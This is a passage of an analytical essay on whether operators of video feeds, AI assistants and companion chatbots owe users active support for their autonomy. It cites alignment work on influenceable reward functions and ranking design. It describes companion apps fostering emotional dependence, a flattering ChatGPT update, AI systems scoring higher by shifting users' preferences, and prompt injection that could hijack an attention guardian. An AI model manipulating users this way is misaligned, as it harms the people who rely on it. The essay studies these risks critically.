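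Hardly any product could meet that standard. The video company would have to prove that an evening of motorcycle clips was good for Marek, and nobody asks a publisher to prove that a thriller is good for its readers. Susser's argument also supports only a weaker standard. He calls it obviously wrong to use invisible influence to make people act against their own interests, and a ban on that is a negative duty. His reasons for going further are practical. Designers have strong incentives to work against users' interests, hidden influence is hard to detect, and a large team may have no single person who feels responsible. These are good reasons to make a company test its product and prove that it isn't harming users, but they don't show that the company must also make its users better off.

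One objection to Goodin's principle is that it creates too many duties. Marek's interests are vulnerable to his sister, his clients and the conductor of the only choir in town, so each of them would owe him something. A defender can accept these duties, because the conductor probably should have asked Marek why he kept missing rehearsals before giving his place away. How much each person owes him would depend on how much he stands to lose and how easily he could turn to someone else.

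This reading of the principle also makes sense of the philosopher John Danaher's warning, which Laitinen and Sahlgren take up, against describing people as helpless in the face of AI, since they still have some control over whether and how they use it. Marek could replace his video app and lose little. He would lose more by replacing a chatbot that remembers a year of confidences, so he depends more on its operator. The principle therefore covers companion apps more clearly than feeds, and it covers a general assistant to the extent that a person has come to rely on it.

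Goodin's account is also limited, as Susser mentions in a note, because Goodin understands vulnerability entirely in terms of welfare. If motorcycles make Marek as happy as singing did, the video company has not damaged any interest that matters on this account. The principle can support a duty to help people examine what they want only if their interests include self-government. Stoljar reports that Mackenzie takes this step, arguing that the value of autonomy should guide responses to vulnerability, partly to avoid objectionable paternalism. On that version, the chatbot's operator should help Marek reach his own view of his sister, even if he would be just as content to adopt the chatbot's.

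### Taking on the role of a friend, coach or therapist

Aylsworth and Castro excused software developers from cultivating autonomy because that isn't the aim of making software. A company can lose this excuse by claiming a different role for its product. Someone who advertises piano lessons and takes the fee has to try to teach the piano. Similarly, a company that sells a chatbot as a coach takes on the job of helping users reach goals they set themselves. If it sells the chatbot as a therapist, it should want users to cope better when they are not using it. Friendship has vaguer aims, but they include caring how a friend's life goes and sometimes telling them they are wrong.

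A company can also take on a role through how its product behaves, whatever its advertising says. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, describes a financial adviser who spends months winning a client's trust. The client tells him about her fears and her family, and comes to rely on his support. He can't then excuse himself by saying that she chose to trust him and that he never promised her anything. Lange then supposes that the adviser was following a script written by his firm, including its techniques for building intimacy. In that case the firm has obligations too, because it designed the system that produced the reliance, knew what the effect would be and benefited from it.

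The operator of a companion app is in the firm's position. It gives the chatbot a memory and a warm personality and has it disclose more about "itself" over time, which encourages people to rely on it. The operator is obliged not to encourage reliance while withholding the protections that reliance calls for, but it isn't obliged to keep the service going forever. Its obligations don't depend on whether the chatbot can have obligations of its own.

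Lange adds a more ambitious argument about who controls the relationship. The norms of personal relationships normally presuppose that each party's contributions are its own, and that no outsider can rewrite how either party behaves or replace one of them while the relationship supposedly continues. Even a chat with a barista meets these conditions, because the manager can set the barista's hours but not their personality. A companion chatbot meets none of them. When OpenAI made ChatGPT much more flattering in April 2025, people used to its earlier manner were talking to something different overnight, until the company reversed the change within days. A user can complain to the chatbot about such a change, but it was made by the company.

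For this reason, Lange thinks it is wrong to design a product that invites the expectations of a personal relationship when its structure can't support them, unless stronger reasons justify doing so. This holds even if the operator gives notice of changes and compensates users fairly.

The resulting duty is less demanding than it sounds, because the operator can meet it either by making sure the product can sustain the expectations it creates or by no longer creating them. The company behind Marek's chatbot could drop the persona and market the product as a writing tool, without ever helping him examine what he wants. That would be a simple solution for new users. But Marek already relies on the chatbot, and a sudden change of personality is what distressed users of Replika. The operator would at least have to manage the change carefully for existing users.

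One objection is that users know they are talking to software. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction* raises the possibility that people see even AI friends in transactional terms, because a company always stands between them and the AI. If so, Marek may not expect any loyalty from his chatbot. Lange replies that the expectations come from how the interaction is designed, not from what users believe about the nature of AI. Someone who knows that a companion is software can still come to expect commitment from it after months of attentive, personal conversation.

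Interviews with users lend this reply some support. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that said they needed their users, made their love conditional on the users' investment, and sometimes claimed to be the only ones who truly understood them. A person can suspect the design's purpose and still respond to it. One participant suspected that the platform was partly trying to nudge people into chatting, but also said that, after a while, it began to feel as though the companion's sense of time consisted almost entirely of their conversations.

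This doesn't fully answer the objection, because people can have expectations that they aren't entitled to. A reader who grieves for a character in a novel has no complaint against the novelist. Lange points out that a companion, unlike a novel, responds to its user over a long period and invites the norms of a relationship. This distinction is most convincing where the operator deliberately encouraged the expectation, and weaker where the user brought it to a product sold for something else.

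### Loyalty to clients and loyalty to shareholders

The law already requires some people to put another person's interests ahead of their own. Lawyers and doctors, for example, are fiduciaries, meaning they owe duties of loyalty and care to clients and patients who have to trust them. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the legal scholar Jack Balkin argued that many online companies should count as "information fiduciaries". People tell a lawyer things they would not tell a stranger, and they usually can't judge whether the lawyer is using the information well. Users of online services are in a similar position. Marek's chatbot has a record of things he has never told his sister, and the video app tracks what keeps him watching at one in the morning, but he knows very little about either company.

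The proposal covers any operator that collects sensitive information and invites users to trust it, so it could apply to a feed as well as a chatbot. Balkin doesn't want to impose all of a doctor's duties on such companies, and he would let them keep earning money from data. His central requirement is that they not use people's information to betray their trust. If Marek tells his chatbot that Sunday evenings are lonely, the operator must not use that fact to send him a pleading message every Sunday at seven.

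In this modest form, loyalty adds little to a ban on manipulation. It would require support only if it came with a fuller duty of care. A good lawyer will point out a risk that the client hasn't asked about. An operator with a comparable duty might have to tell Marek that he now opens the app twice as often as he did in the spring, even though knowing this could lead him to use it less.

Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized the proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). The directors of a company such as Facebook already owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders, so they can't also give users undivided loyalty. The conflict is constant when a company earns its money by holding people's attention and selling advertising. Suppose that the video app earns €40 a year from each of 50 million users, and that a ranking they would prefer on reflection would cut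 viewing and revenue by 10 per cent. Loyalty to users would then cost €200 million a year. Khan and Pozen doubt that a general duty of loyalty could change such a business much, and they worry that it would distract from structural reforms, such as stronger competition law.

Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors must serve shareholders within the law. If a legislature gave companies duties to users, directors would have to comply, just as they comply with laws on pollution or workplace safety. This answers the legal part of the objection well. The moral part has a similar answer. A company can't refuse to pay a supplier just because the money would otherwise go to shareholders, and if it owes users something, its duty to investors doesn't remove that obligation either.

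In practice, a company that stands to lose €200 million will still look for the narrowest possible reading of "loyalty". The conflict may be milder for products funded by subscriptions, but it doesn't disappear, because a lonely subscriber who grows more attached is less likely to cancel. A company's legal form might also help. Flourish, the only app in De Freitas and colleagues' audit that produced no manipulative farewells, belongs to a public benefit corporation, though one app is little evidence of the legal form's effect.

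### The standards of a good relationship

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, in *The Code That Binds Us* (2024), begin with relationships between people and ask what makes them morally appropriate. They are looking for minimum requirements, not a description of the ideal friend, and most of them worked for Google when they wrote the paper. They settle on four values:

- **Benefit:** a relationship whose burdens consistently outweigh its benefits is presumably not an appropriate one.
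- **Flourishing:** people should have room to develop into the kind of person they want to be.
- **Autonomy:** people should be able to act on motives of their own, without undue outside influence.
- **Care:** those who look after others should be attentive to their needs and take responsibility for meeting them.

Manzini and colleagues then apply these values to AI assistants. An assistant that always agrees with Marek may please him each evening but fail to support his flourishing, because he never has to ask whether he was unfair to his sister. They worry that developers who follow only immediate preferences will never build something that supports personal growth for those who want it, though they don't claim that everyone should use an assistant for self-improvement. On autonomy, they say that developers should not deliberately create emotional dependence, and should also test for dependence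 they didn't intend. They suggest that developers could learn from therapists, whose professional norms combine friendliness with emotional distance.

The most distinctive duty comes from care. Manzini and colleagues argue that developers should take responsibility for needs that users depend on them to meet, and should take steps to protect users if the service has to end. In one of their examples, a visually impaired person decides not to join an assistance programme because an AI assistant already helps them find their way around the city. If the developer later withdraws the assistant, that person loses help they had relied on instead of the programme. Developers should also ask users what they need. Developers who can't meet a need competently should work with experts or refrain from building a product for it.

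These duties can go well beyond what private companies normally accept, and they also concern people other than the user. A relationship with an assistant might benefit the user and still be inappropriate if it led them to neglect loved ones who materially depend on them. Marek's sister doesn't depend on him in that way, but a small child would.

Manzini and colleagues argue that some of the risks of AI assistants come from the ways they differ from people. They accept that an assistant can simulate care without caring, and that some people may want an AI precisely because it isn't a person. A critic might say that the comparison with human relationships fails because a chatbot has no concern for anyone. But a friend who exploits Marek's attachment can lose his respect or face his anger, while an assistant can't be punished in these ways. The duties fall on the developer, who is always a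 third party to the relationship.

That answer explains why users may need protection, but standards for friends don't automatically bind the company that made the chatbot. Marek's relationship, if he has one, is with the chatbot, and he may not even know the company's name. Lange's argument about reliance can explain why the company has obligations, since it ties them to the expectations that the company designed the product to create. The appeal to good relationships then describes what the company should provide.

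This approach applies to a growing range of AI systems. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) expect people to perceive deeper relationships with AI as it becomes more personalised and does more on their behalf. An assistant that books Marek's travel, answers his messages and remembers his worries may come to matter to him as much as a product sold for companionship.

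### A feed, an assistant and a companion

The table compares what each argument would ask of three products. The entries assume that the operator already meets the standard of non-interference.

| Basis of the duty | General video feed | General assistant | Companion app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions of autonomy | Explain the ranking and how it has changed; broader help is hard to demand from one company | Explain its influence, and avoid weakening users' trust in their own judgement | As for an assistant, with more at stake for a user's self-image |
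| Power over dependants | Test for harm and correct it | More protection as a user hands over more decisions | Strong protection, because the operator encourages attachment and profits from it |
| Undertaken role | Little, unless the company promises more than entertainment | Depends on how the company presents the product and what it knows about its use | Serve the aims of the role, or stop claiming it |
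| Loyalty | Don't use data against users; advertising makes anything more costly | Don't exploit confidences; perhaps warn users of risks | As for an assistant, with more intimate confidences to protect |
| Good relationships | Hardly applies | Applies as a relationship develops | Applies in full |

The companion app is the strongest case because the arguments make up for each other's weaknesses there. The argument from autonomy didn't identify who should help Marek, but a company that has encouraged him to confide in its product is an obvious candidate. Under the argument from roles, the company could avoid its obligation by making the product less like a friend, but because Marek depends on it, the company can't simply change it suddenly. If Khan and Pozen are right that fiduciary law is the wrong tool, the other arguments still apply.

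Some users depend on companions in the way these arguments assume. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) examined 12 people's conversations that contained signs of relational harm. These users turned to companions for emotional support, advice and romance, and one treated a chatbot called Psychologist as a therapist and adviser. Seeing the chatbot as a genuine companion and becoming emotionally dependent on it could accompany these harms. A dozen selected cases can't show how common this is or what caused it, but they show that the duty would protect real people.

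A general assistant is harder to classify, because the same product can be a spreadsheet helper for one person and a confidant for another. Manzini and colleagues describe a young person who uses an AI tutor to learn coding and starts telling it about personal troubles. The company didn't sell the tutor as a counsellor, so it can fairly say it never took on that role, but it can't say so indefinitely if its own data show that many users confide in the tutor and the company keeps making the tutor warmer. The company's duties would then vary from user to user, and it would need a way to notice who had come to depend on the tutor.

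The feed is the most disputed case. It doesn't address Marek as a friend, and he can replace it without losing a confidant. The experiments on feeds have mostly found small effects, and none has measured the kind of change he went through. A defender of non-interference can therefore accept these arguments almost entirely for companions and still deny that a video company owes its users active help.

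The feed is worse than the chatbot in one respect, though, because its influence is harder to notice. Marek knows he is talking to the chatbot and can remember what it told him, but he never sees the choral clips that the ranking left out. Susser's argument about hidden influence therefore fits the feed better, and so many people use feeds that even a small average effect could matter. This supports a duty to test and explain the ranking, so Marek could reasonably demand a record of how his feed has changed since January. It is much harder to argue that he could also demand the monthly prompt, because that depends on a duty to promote autonomy, which the company could meet in other ways.

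## Formal tests for acceptable preference change

To avoid changing Marek for the worse, a company would need a way to tell which changes are worse. AI alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems act as people want, have proposed mathematical tests for this. Preference satisfaction can't be the test once a system changes the preferences, and it can even favour a change that the person would object to both before and after it happened.

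*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives an example, with invented numbers, in which a system can either influence a person or do nothing at each step. At first, the person gives 5 points to a step in which the system does nothing and 0 to one in which it influences them. Influence puts them in a more generous frame of mind, in which they give every step 20 more points, so inaction gets 25 and influence gets 20. The person prefers inaction in both frames of mind. But over ten steps, doing nothing scores 50 points, while influencing them for nine steps and then stopping scores 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. Influence scores higher only because the calculation adds points from the two frames of mind as if a point meant the same thing in both.

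### A model with changing preferences

Engineers often describe a system that acts repeatedly as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system takes an action, the action affects what state the world will be in next, and a fixed reward function says how many points the step was worth. Carroll and colleagues' version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, lets the reward function change. It has five parts, written ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

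- **S** is the set of possible states of the world, such as which accounts Marek follows and whether he has a place in the choir.
- **Θ** (theta) is the set of states of mind he could be in. Each one, θ, determines how he evaluates things.
- **A** is the set of actions open to the system, such as the clips it could show him.
- **T** gives the probability of each next state of the world and each next state of mind, depending on the current ones and the action.
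- **R_θ** is a family of reward functions, one for each θ.

The last part does most of the work. Each θ can score any step, including steps that happen while Marek is in a different state of mind, so his January preferences can score an evening in December. A policy, π, is a rule for choosing actions. Its value by the standards of θ over H steps is

EU_θ(π) = E_π [ Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ], summing from t = 0 to H − 1.

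The formula uses θ to score every step, whatever his state of mind at the time, then adds up the scores and averages the total over the possible outcomes. A state of mind includes beliefs, moods and biases as well as preferences, because the methods engineers use to learn what people want pick up all of these together. A "preference set" is one θ and the scores it gives.

### Opposite verdicts on the same choice

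Suppose Marek will keep up his music practice if a video app leaves him alone, but will spend his evenings on the feed if the app shifts his preferences. By his original preferences, a life with practice is worth 8 and a life with the feed is worth 3, so leaving him alone is better. By the shifted preferences, practice is worth 4 and the feed 9, so shifting him is better. Carroll and colleagues call a case like this normatively ambiguous, because no policy is best by every set of preferences.

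Always going by the January preferences could trap Marek in them. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that went by his first opinions would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. This standard also leaves an incentive to change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life of one. A system serving his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

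*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes a related danger, using a mathematical model of a society in which everyone has an AI assistant. Each assistant keeps an estimate, M, of its user's values, V, and updates it gradually: M(t+1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t). It also pulls the user towards that estimate by α × (M − V). If Marek's position on some question moves from 0 to 1, with λ at 0.1 and α at 0.2, the assistant's estimate rises only to 0.1, so it pulls him back by 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. In the model, a fixed pull like this can stop people from adapting their values when circumstances change. The pull is an assumption of the model, so this is not evidence about real users. But if assistants do pull in this way, keeping someone's preferences from changing is also a form of influence.

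If Marek instead rates whichever life he ends up with, by the preferences he has then, shifting his preferences scores 9 and leaving them alone scores 8. The app can therefore score higher by changing the preferences he judges with. Carroll and colleagues argue that training chatbots on people's ratings of finished replies comes close to using this standard.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed a compromise in which a person making a decision weighs their past, present and future values. With equal weights, leaving Marek alone scores (8 + 4) ÷ 2 = 6 and shifting him scores (3 + 9) ÷ 2 = 6. The verdict therefore depends on whether his January values get slightly more or slightly less weight than his December values, and the scores don't determine what the weights should be.

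### A veto for every preference set

Carroll and colleagues suggest a way to avoid choosing between preference sets. A policy passes their test, which they call unambiguous desirability, if it is at least as good as inaction by every preference set that the system could bring about:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction), for every θ in Θ.

The app in Marek's example could also follow a supportive policy, recommending recordings of whatever the choir is rehearsing and recommending nothing on rehearsal nights. This policy is worth 9 by his January preferences and 5 by the shifted ones.

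| Policy | Value by January preferences | Value by shifted preferences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone | 8 | 4 | Passes |
| Shift him to the feed | 3 | 9 | Fails, because 3 is less than 8 |
| Support his practice | 9 | 5 | Passes |

Inaction always passes the test because it is at least as good as itself. The test can therefore permit support but never require it. This makes it a formal version of non-interference, since an operator can fully comply by staying out of Marek's life.

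The test is stricter than a ban on coercion, deception and manipulation because it depends only on results. An honest feed that slowly replaced Marek's practice with viewing would not count as manipulative under most definitions, but it would fail the test. A friend whose garage gradually took over his rehearsal nights would also fail, although the friend has done nothing wrong. The test makes more sense as a precaution for designers than as an account of what wrongs people.

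Carroll and colleagues' full rule, ParetoUD, also rejects a policy if another passing policy is at least as good by every preference set and better by at least one. Support beats inaction by 9 to 8 and by 5 to 4, so the rule rejects inaction and selects support. In another of their examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would regard staying stuck as the worst outcome whether undecided, set on cooking or set on teaching, so under the rule the system should encourage one career or the other, though the rule doesn't determine which. But ParetoUD is a rule for a designer who already wants to help, and it gives no reason why a company that would rather do nothing owes anyone that help.

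The rule also recommends support less often than these examples suggest. A singing tutor worth 10 by Marek's January preferences and 3 by the shifted ones would fail, because 3 is less than 4, even if the app had never shifted his preferences and he were still keen to sing. A policy must pass under every preference set the system could produce, whether or not the system ever produces it. The more ways a system has of changing people, the more preference sets its policies must satisfy, and often only inaction will satisfy them all. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this is the rule's main drawback.

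They describe their test as generalising one that Pettigrew proposed for nudges, which requires people to judge a nudge beneficial both before and after it. Pettigrew was responding to a weaker standard that requires only approval afterwards, which a manipulative nudge can itself produce.

### What the numbers leave out

The result also depends on what counts as inaction for a feed, which has no neutral setting. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the inactive option because a feed ranked by upvotes would show it by default, though they admit this is somewhat arbitrary. The choice can reverse the result. Suppose the video company says that without its app, Marek would have used a rival's and become hooked on that feed. The baseline is then worth 3 and 9 instead of 8 and 4. Shifting him now passes, because it leaves him no worse off than the rival would,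 while supporting his practice fails, because 5 is less than 9.

The same numbers can also describe cases that differ morally. In one example from Carroll and colleagues, a system could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He strongly objects beforehand but would strongly approve afterwards. In another, an AI personal trainer could nudge Diana off the sofa. While she is tired she doesn't want nudges, but once she is energised she wants them, even for times when she is tired. The two cases are mathematically identical. Many people would condemn what happens to Bob but see some merit in nudging Diana. A formula that uses only the numbers can't match both judgments, because it must treat the cases alike, and the every-preference-set test forbids both.

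The model also can't directly represent a preference about changing. Its reward functions score actions and states of the world, but not the change from one set of preferences to another. The model therefore doesn't separately represent Marek's wish that he didn't want the feed, or any alienation he might feel on learning how his wants arose. Frankfurt's and Christman's accounts of autonomy depend on these attitudes, and Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model to include them.

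### Limits on conflict, regret and influence

Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* builds on this model and puts limits on how a person may change. The system tries to improve the user's estimated well-being using only policies that stay within those limits. The model represents the user's beliefs separately from their preferences, which it divides into layers: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of their identity, and abstract values. On a given evening, Marek might want to watch another clip, intend to be up early for a client, think of himself as a singer, and value loyalty to his family.

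The limit on inner conflict applies to the whole period from t = 0 to T:

Σ γᵗ D(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε.

D measures how far the layers recommend incompatible actions in situation sₜ. It is high when Marek's immediate want favours the feed but his idea of himself favours rehearsal. The factor γ ≤ 1 can make later conflict count for less, and ε is the tolerance.

The limit on influence compares the user's expected preferences under the system's policy, π, with those under a baseline policy, π₀. If Δₜ is the distance between the two at time t, the limit requires

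Σ Δₜ ≤ B, and Δₜ ≤ δ at every t.

B is a budget for the whole period, and δ is a cap. Suppose Marek's interest in singing, on a scale from 0 to 1, would have stayed at 0.8 without the app. If it instead falls by 0.05 a month, the gap between 0.8 and his actual interest grows from 0.05 in January to 0.60 in December, and the monthly gaps add up to 3.9. With a budget of 4 and a cap of 0.5, this change stays within the budget but exceeds the cap in November. A feed that cut his interest by 0.3 in January and then held it there would satisfy both limits, with gaps adding up to 3.6. The cap limits the size of the gap at any one time, not the speed of change as Kanwal and Tran intend. To limit speed, their formula would have to compare each month's gap with the previous one.

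Three further limits concern regret, false beliefs and options. At the end of the period, the user's regret about what happened should not exceed a set tolerance. The system should not, in expectation, increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape the user's preferences, though this limit doesn't cover moral disagreements. And when the system is unsure what someone wants, it should favour policies that keep their options open, though Kanwal and Tran give no formula for this.

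A system could meet some of these limits in unwelcome ways. Marek's inner conflict would disappear if he stopped thinking of himself as a singer, so a feed could meet the limit on conflict by weakening his commitment to singing. The limit on regret uses his preferences in December, which the feed may have changed, so the feed could meet that limit if he no longer cared about the choir by then. The limit on influence could rule out both cases, but only with a sensible baseline and a tight enough budget.

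Unlike the every-preference-set test, these limits can sometimes require the operator to help the user. The formula for inner conflict counts all of a user's conflict, whatever caused it. If Marek had arrived in January already torn between his evenings and his ambitions, an app that did nothing might exceed the tolerance, and it could comply only by helping him resolve the conflict. Kanwal and Tran may not have intended this, since they describe the tolerance as a limit on the conflict the system causes. On that narrower reading, the operator again only has to avoid making things worse.

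### Telling real change from noise

All these tests require someone to know what a person's preferences are and how they have changed, which is hard even when no persuasive product is involved. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as their number of dependent children and the years of life they stood to gain. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of these came up twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks, answers to the same comparison changed about 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average. They changed more often when the comparison involved more trade-offs.

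Variation on this scale could easily hide the effect of a feed or look like one. Suppose people give something other than their usual answer 6 per cent of the time, at random. If a researcher asks them the same question in January and December, about 11 per cent will give different answers although nothing about them has changed. If people depart from their usual answer 20 per cent of the time, 32 per cent will give different answers. This makes it especially hard to detect a change in any one person, such as Marek.

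Some of the instability in the kidney study followed a pattern, with about half of the participants tending to rely on fewer considerations as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have been tired. An AI that learns from people's choices should follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second, but a record of choices looks the same in both. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well. Their participants were laypeople judging imaginary patients over a few days, so the figures may not carry over to how someone spends their evenings for a year. Changes over a year could also be larger, which would make them easier to detect.

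Satisfaction ratings can fail to show that an AI has influenced someone. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted decisions, found that personalisation changed what participants did without detectably changing how they evaluated the AI. But participants who received personalisation based on their context reported feeling more influenced. Asking Marek whether the chatbot influences him might therefore reveal something that a star rating would miss.

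### Who would set the tolerances

For now, nobody can fill in most of the terms in these formulas for a particular user. No instrument can separate the layers of someone's preferences, and nobody can observe how Marek would have developed without the app. Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave open the measures of distance, the baseline and the tolerances, because each involves a moral choice as well as a technical one, but they argue that requirements should become stricter as a system gains influence.

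An operator is badly placed to make these choices alone, because a generous budget for influence lets it keep any changes that increase viewing. Marek could choose for himself, but his choice would have the same weaknesses as his consent and would also depend on how the company worded the question. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people view a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die.

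People disagree about how much they want AI to influence them, so a single limit set by a regulator wouldn't suit everyone. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 per cent of respondents objected to AI that advances a position and tries to influence users. Many of them wanted to make their own decisions, and others worried about bias. The rest didn't necessarily welcome such influence. But a budget of zero would also rule out an AI language tutor or fitness coach, whose users want it to change them.

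The most defensible arrangement is probably one where a regulator caps what any company may do and users can choose a stricter limit for themselves. Marek could then tighten his limit whenever he liked. It is less clear what should happen if he asks to loosen it one night after three hours on the feed.

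## Supportive design in feeds

Limits on influence can stop a feed from changing Marek too much, but they don't help him work out what he wants to watch or act on it. Somebody has to build features for that. Brown argues for controls and explanations because people need both to be authentic. On Brown's account, authenticity includes volitional alignment (acting on desires one endorses on reflection, as Frankfurt described) and self-understanding (knowing what those desires are).

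### What behaviour reveals

Brown argues that current feeds frustrate second-order desires by design, because they learn mainly from behaviour, which is a poor guide to such desires. Brown draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who held in the 1970s that observers can't infer people's preferences from their actions. Someone who sees a smoker light a cigarette can't tell whether the smoker is enjoying a reward or feels ashamed of buying another pack. Likewise, the video app records that Marek watched for ninety minutes, but not that he wished he had gone to bed.

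Some behaviour is more informative than this. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with participants from seven large platforms. They thought deliberate actions, such as bookmarking a post or following its creator, were generally more valuable for keeping users than passive ones. Brown's objection therefore applies more to viewing time than to bookmarks. But even returning to a feed doesn't mean endorsing it, as Marek's evenings there show.

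Milli and colleagues compared engagement with what people say they want in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. They asked users whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but its political choices 0.18 standard deviations lower. Engagement ranking therefore served people's stated wishes worse on politics, where it also favoured angry and partisan tweets. A strong reading of Brown would predict worse ratings across the board, which the study did not find.

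### Asking people what they want to see

The obvious remedy is to ask users. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about single items, with questions such as "Is this post worth your time?" A platform surveys a small sample of users and trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer. It can then add the prediction to its ranking formula as another term.

The carburettor tutorial scored 2.26 points earlier, and the angry clip scored 3.28. Suppose the model predicts a 0.7 chance that Marek would call the tutorial worth his time, and a 0.2 chance for the angry clip. A weight of 3 on this prediction adds 2.1 points to the tutorial and 0.6 to the angry clip, so the tutorial ranks first, by 4.36 to 3.88. Any weight above about 2 would have the same result.

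This method requires almost no effort from Marek, but the predictions are rough. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so its model accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in the actual answers.

Better predictions would still leave some problems. Milli and colleagues used each person's actual answers to simulate a feed, keeping the ten tweets the person most wanted of the roughly twenty they had judged. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's own selection. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side, and less hostile because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's selection. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, the feed contained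 far less hostility towards the other side, without showing people more tweets from their own. Nobody used either simulated feed, and a platform would have far more than twenty tweets to choose from.

A user's answers about single items can also differ from their considered preference about a whole evening. Marek could truthfully say yes to each of forty motorcycle clips and still regret watching all forty. Asking him on a Sunday morning how he wanted to spend his viewing time in the coming week would come closer to his second-order desires, though he would have to stop and think.

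### Telling the feed in words

Language models let people describe what they want instead of rating clips. Marek could write, "More choral music, and nothing about motorcycles after ten." The software would rank candidate clips by how well they matched his request.

The philosophers Schuster and Lazar (2024), in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, propose a more ambitious version, an "attention guardian" that browses platforms on a user's behalf. It would ask about the user's values, follow up on vague answers, and nudge them when they slipped into habits they had said they wanted to avoid. It could also explain its choices with reasons the user can assess. For example, it might say that it usually hides culture-war posts because they make the user angry, but is showing this one because it concerns an important referendum.

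A guardian of this kind would take time to use, and Schuster and Lazar accept that users may not want to spend it. Hidden instructions in the posts it reads could also hijack it, and a hijacked guardian could be more manipulative than an ordinary feed.

People may not write requests even when they can. In *PILOT* (2025), ten people tried several sets of feed controls. When a set included both buttons on each post and a box for written requests, nine used the buttons and only four wrote a request, because participants had already built what they wanted with the other controls. None of the designs let people specify the overall mix of posts in the feed, which Marek would need to do to get fewer motorcycles without banning them.

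### Explanations

Brown's case for explanations starts from the idea that feeds can usefully prompt people to ask questions about themselves. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic". The recommendations raised the question of her sexuality without settling it. Friends and relatives can also raise such questions, but Brown points out that a record of someone's behaviour may contain things they have never told their friends.

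The danger is that people guess wrongly why they are seeing something. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim in London whose feed fills with posts for conservative Muslim women. Farah concludes that she must behave like a conservative, and cuts down contact with her family. But the system chose the posts mainly because she lives in Whitechapel, where many Muslims live. Marek could make a similar mistake if he took his feed as proof that he had always been a mechanic at heart, when much of it followed from one clip he lingered over in February.

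"Recommended because users like you watched it" would help neither of them, because it doesn't specify whether "like you" refers to their behaviour or their address. Brown therefore wants explanations to state which similarities the system used. This is difficult because large models often find patterns that people have no name for, and explanations added afterwards may give little insight into how the model works. A company could get around part of the problem by rerunning the ranking with one event deleted from Marek's history. If removing the February clip made 28 of the next 40 motorcycle clips disappear, the company could tell him so without having to interpret the model.

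An explanation still leaves Marek to decide what to do, and it is of limited use unless the feed also gives him a control to act on it. Platforms are under little commercial pressure to provide explanations, as Cunningham and colleagues found no strong evidence that they affect whether users stay.

### Starting again

A reset deletes the profile a system has learned, so the system starts predicting from scratch. People already improvise resets. Participants in the interview study *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) described leaving an app for a while to let the recommendations "cool down", and one returned to find fewer of the kind he had tired of. Another, after finishing one long video, had to mark related posts "Not interested" several times to offset it.

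A reset button would spare them this work, but it would delete whatever trace remained of Marek's interest in choral music along with the motorcycles. It might also leave him following the same accounts, and the X experiment suggests that followed accounts can carry an algorithm's influence into a feed that doesn't use one. If he watched the same kinds of clips the next evening, the system would soon rebuild much the same profile.

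The company could instead keep a copy of his January profile and let him browse with it for an evening. He would see what he used to like beside what he likes now, and could keep either profile or mix them. This would help him examine the change as well as undo it, but the company would have to store old data about him.

### Stopping points and time limits

Infinite scroll and autoplay remove the natural stopping point that a newspaper has when its pages run out. *Beyond Algorethics* (Machidon, 2025) lists both among the features that keep people engaged far beyond their original intention. A designer can restore a stopping point by ending the feed after twenty clips and making the user choose to continue. The details of such measures matter, though. The celebrity sleep reminders on the Chinese video platform were meant to get people to bed, but late-night use rose.

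A time limit lets people decide in a calmer moment how long to spend on a feed. In an experiment published in 2022, which Brown describes, the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song let people set screen-time limits on their smartphones that they could not easily override. Although they were not paid to do so, 78 per cent set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks. Over twelve weeks, screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent.

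This is the best evidence that many people have second-order desires about their screen time that can't be seen in their behaviour. Marek's wish to watch less would be clear from his choice of a limit, but never from his viewing log. The limit has to be hard to override because otherwise he can reconsider it at eleven at night, when he wants one more clip.

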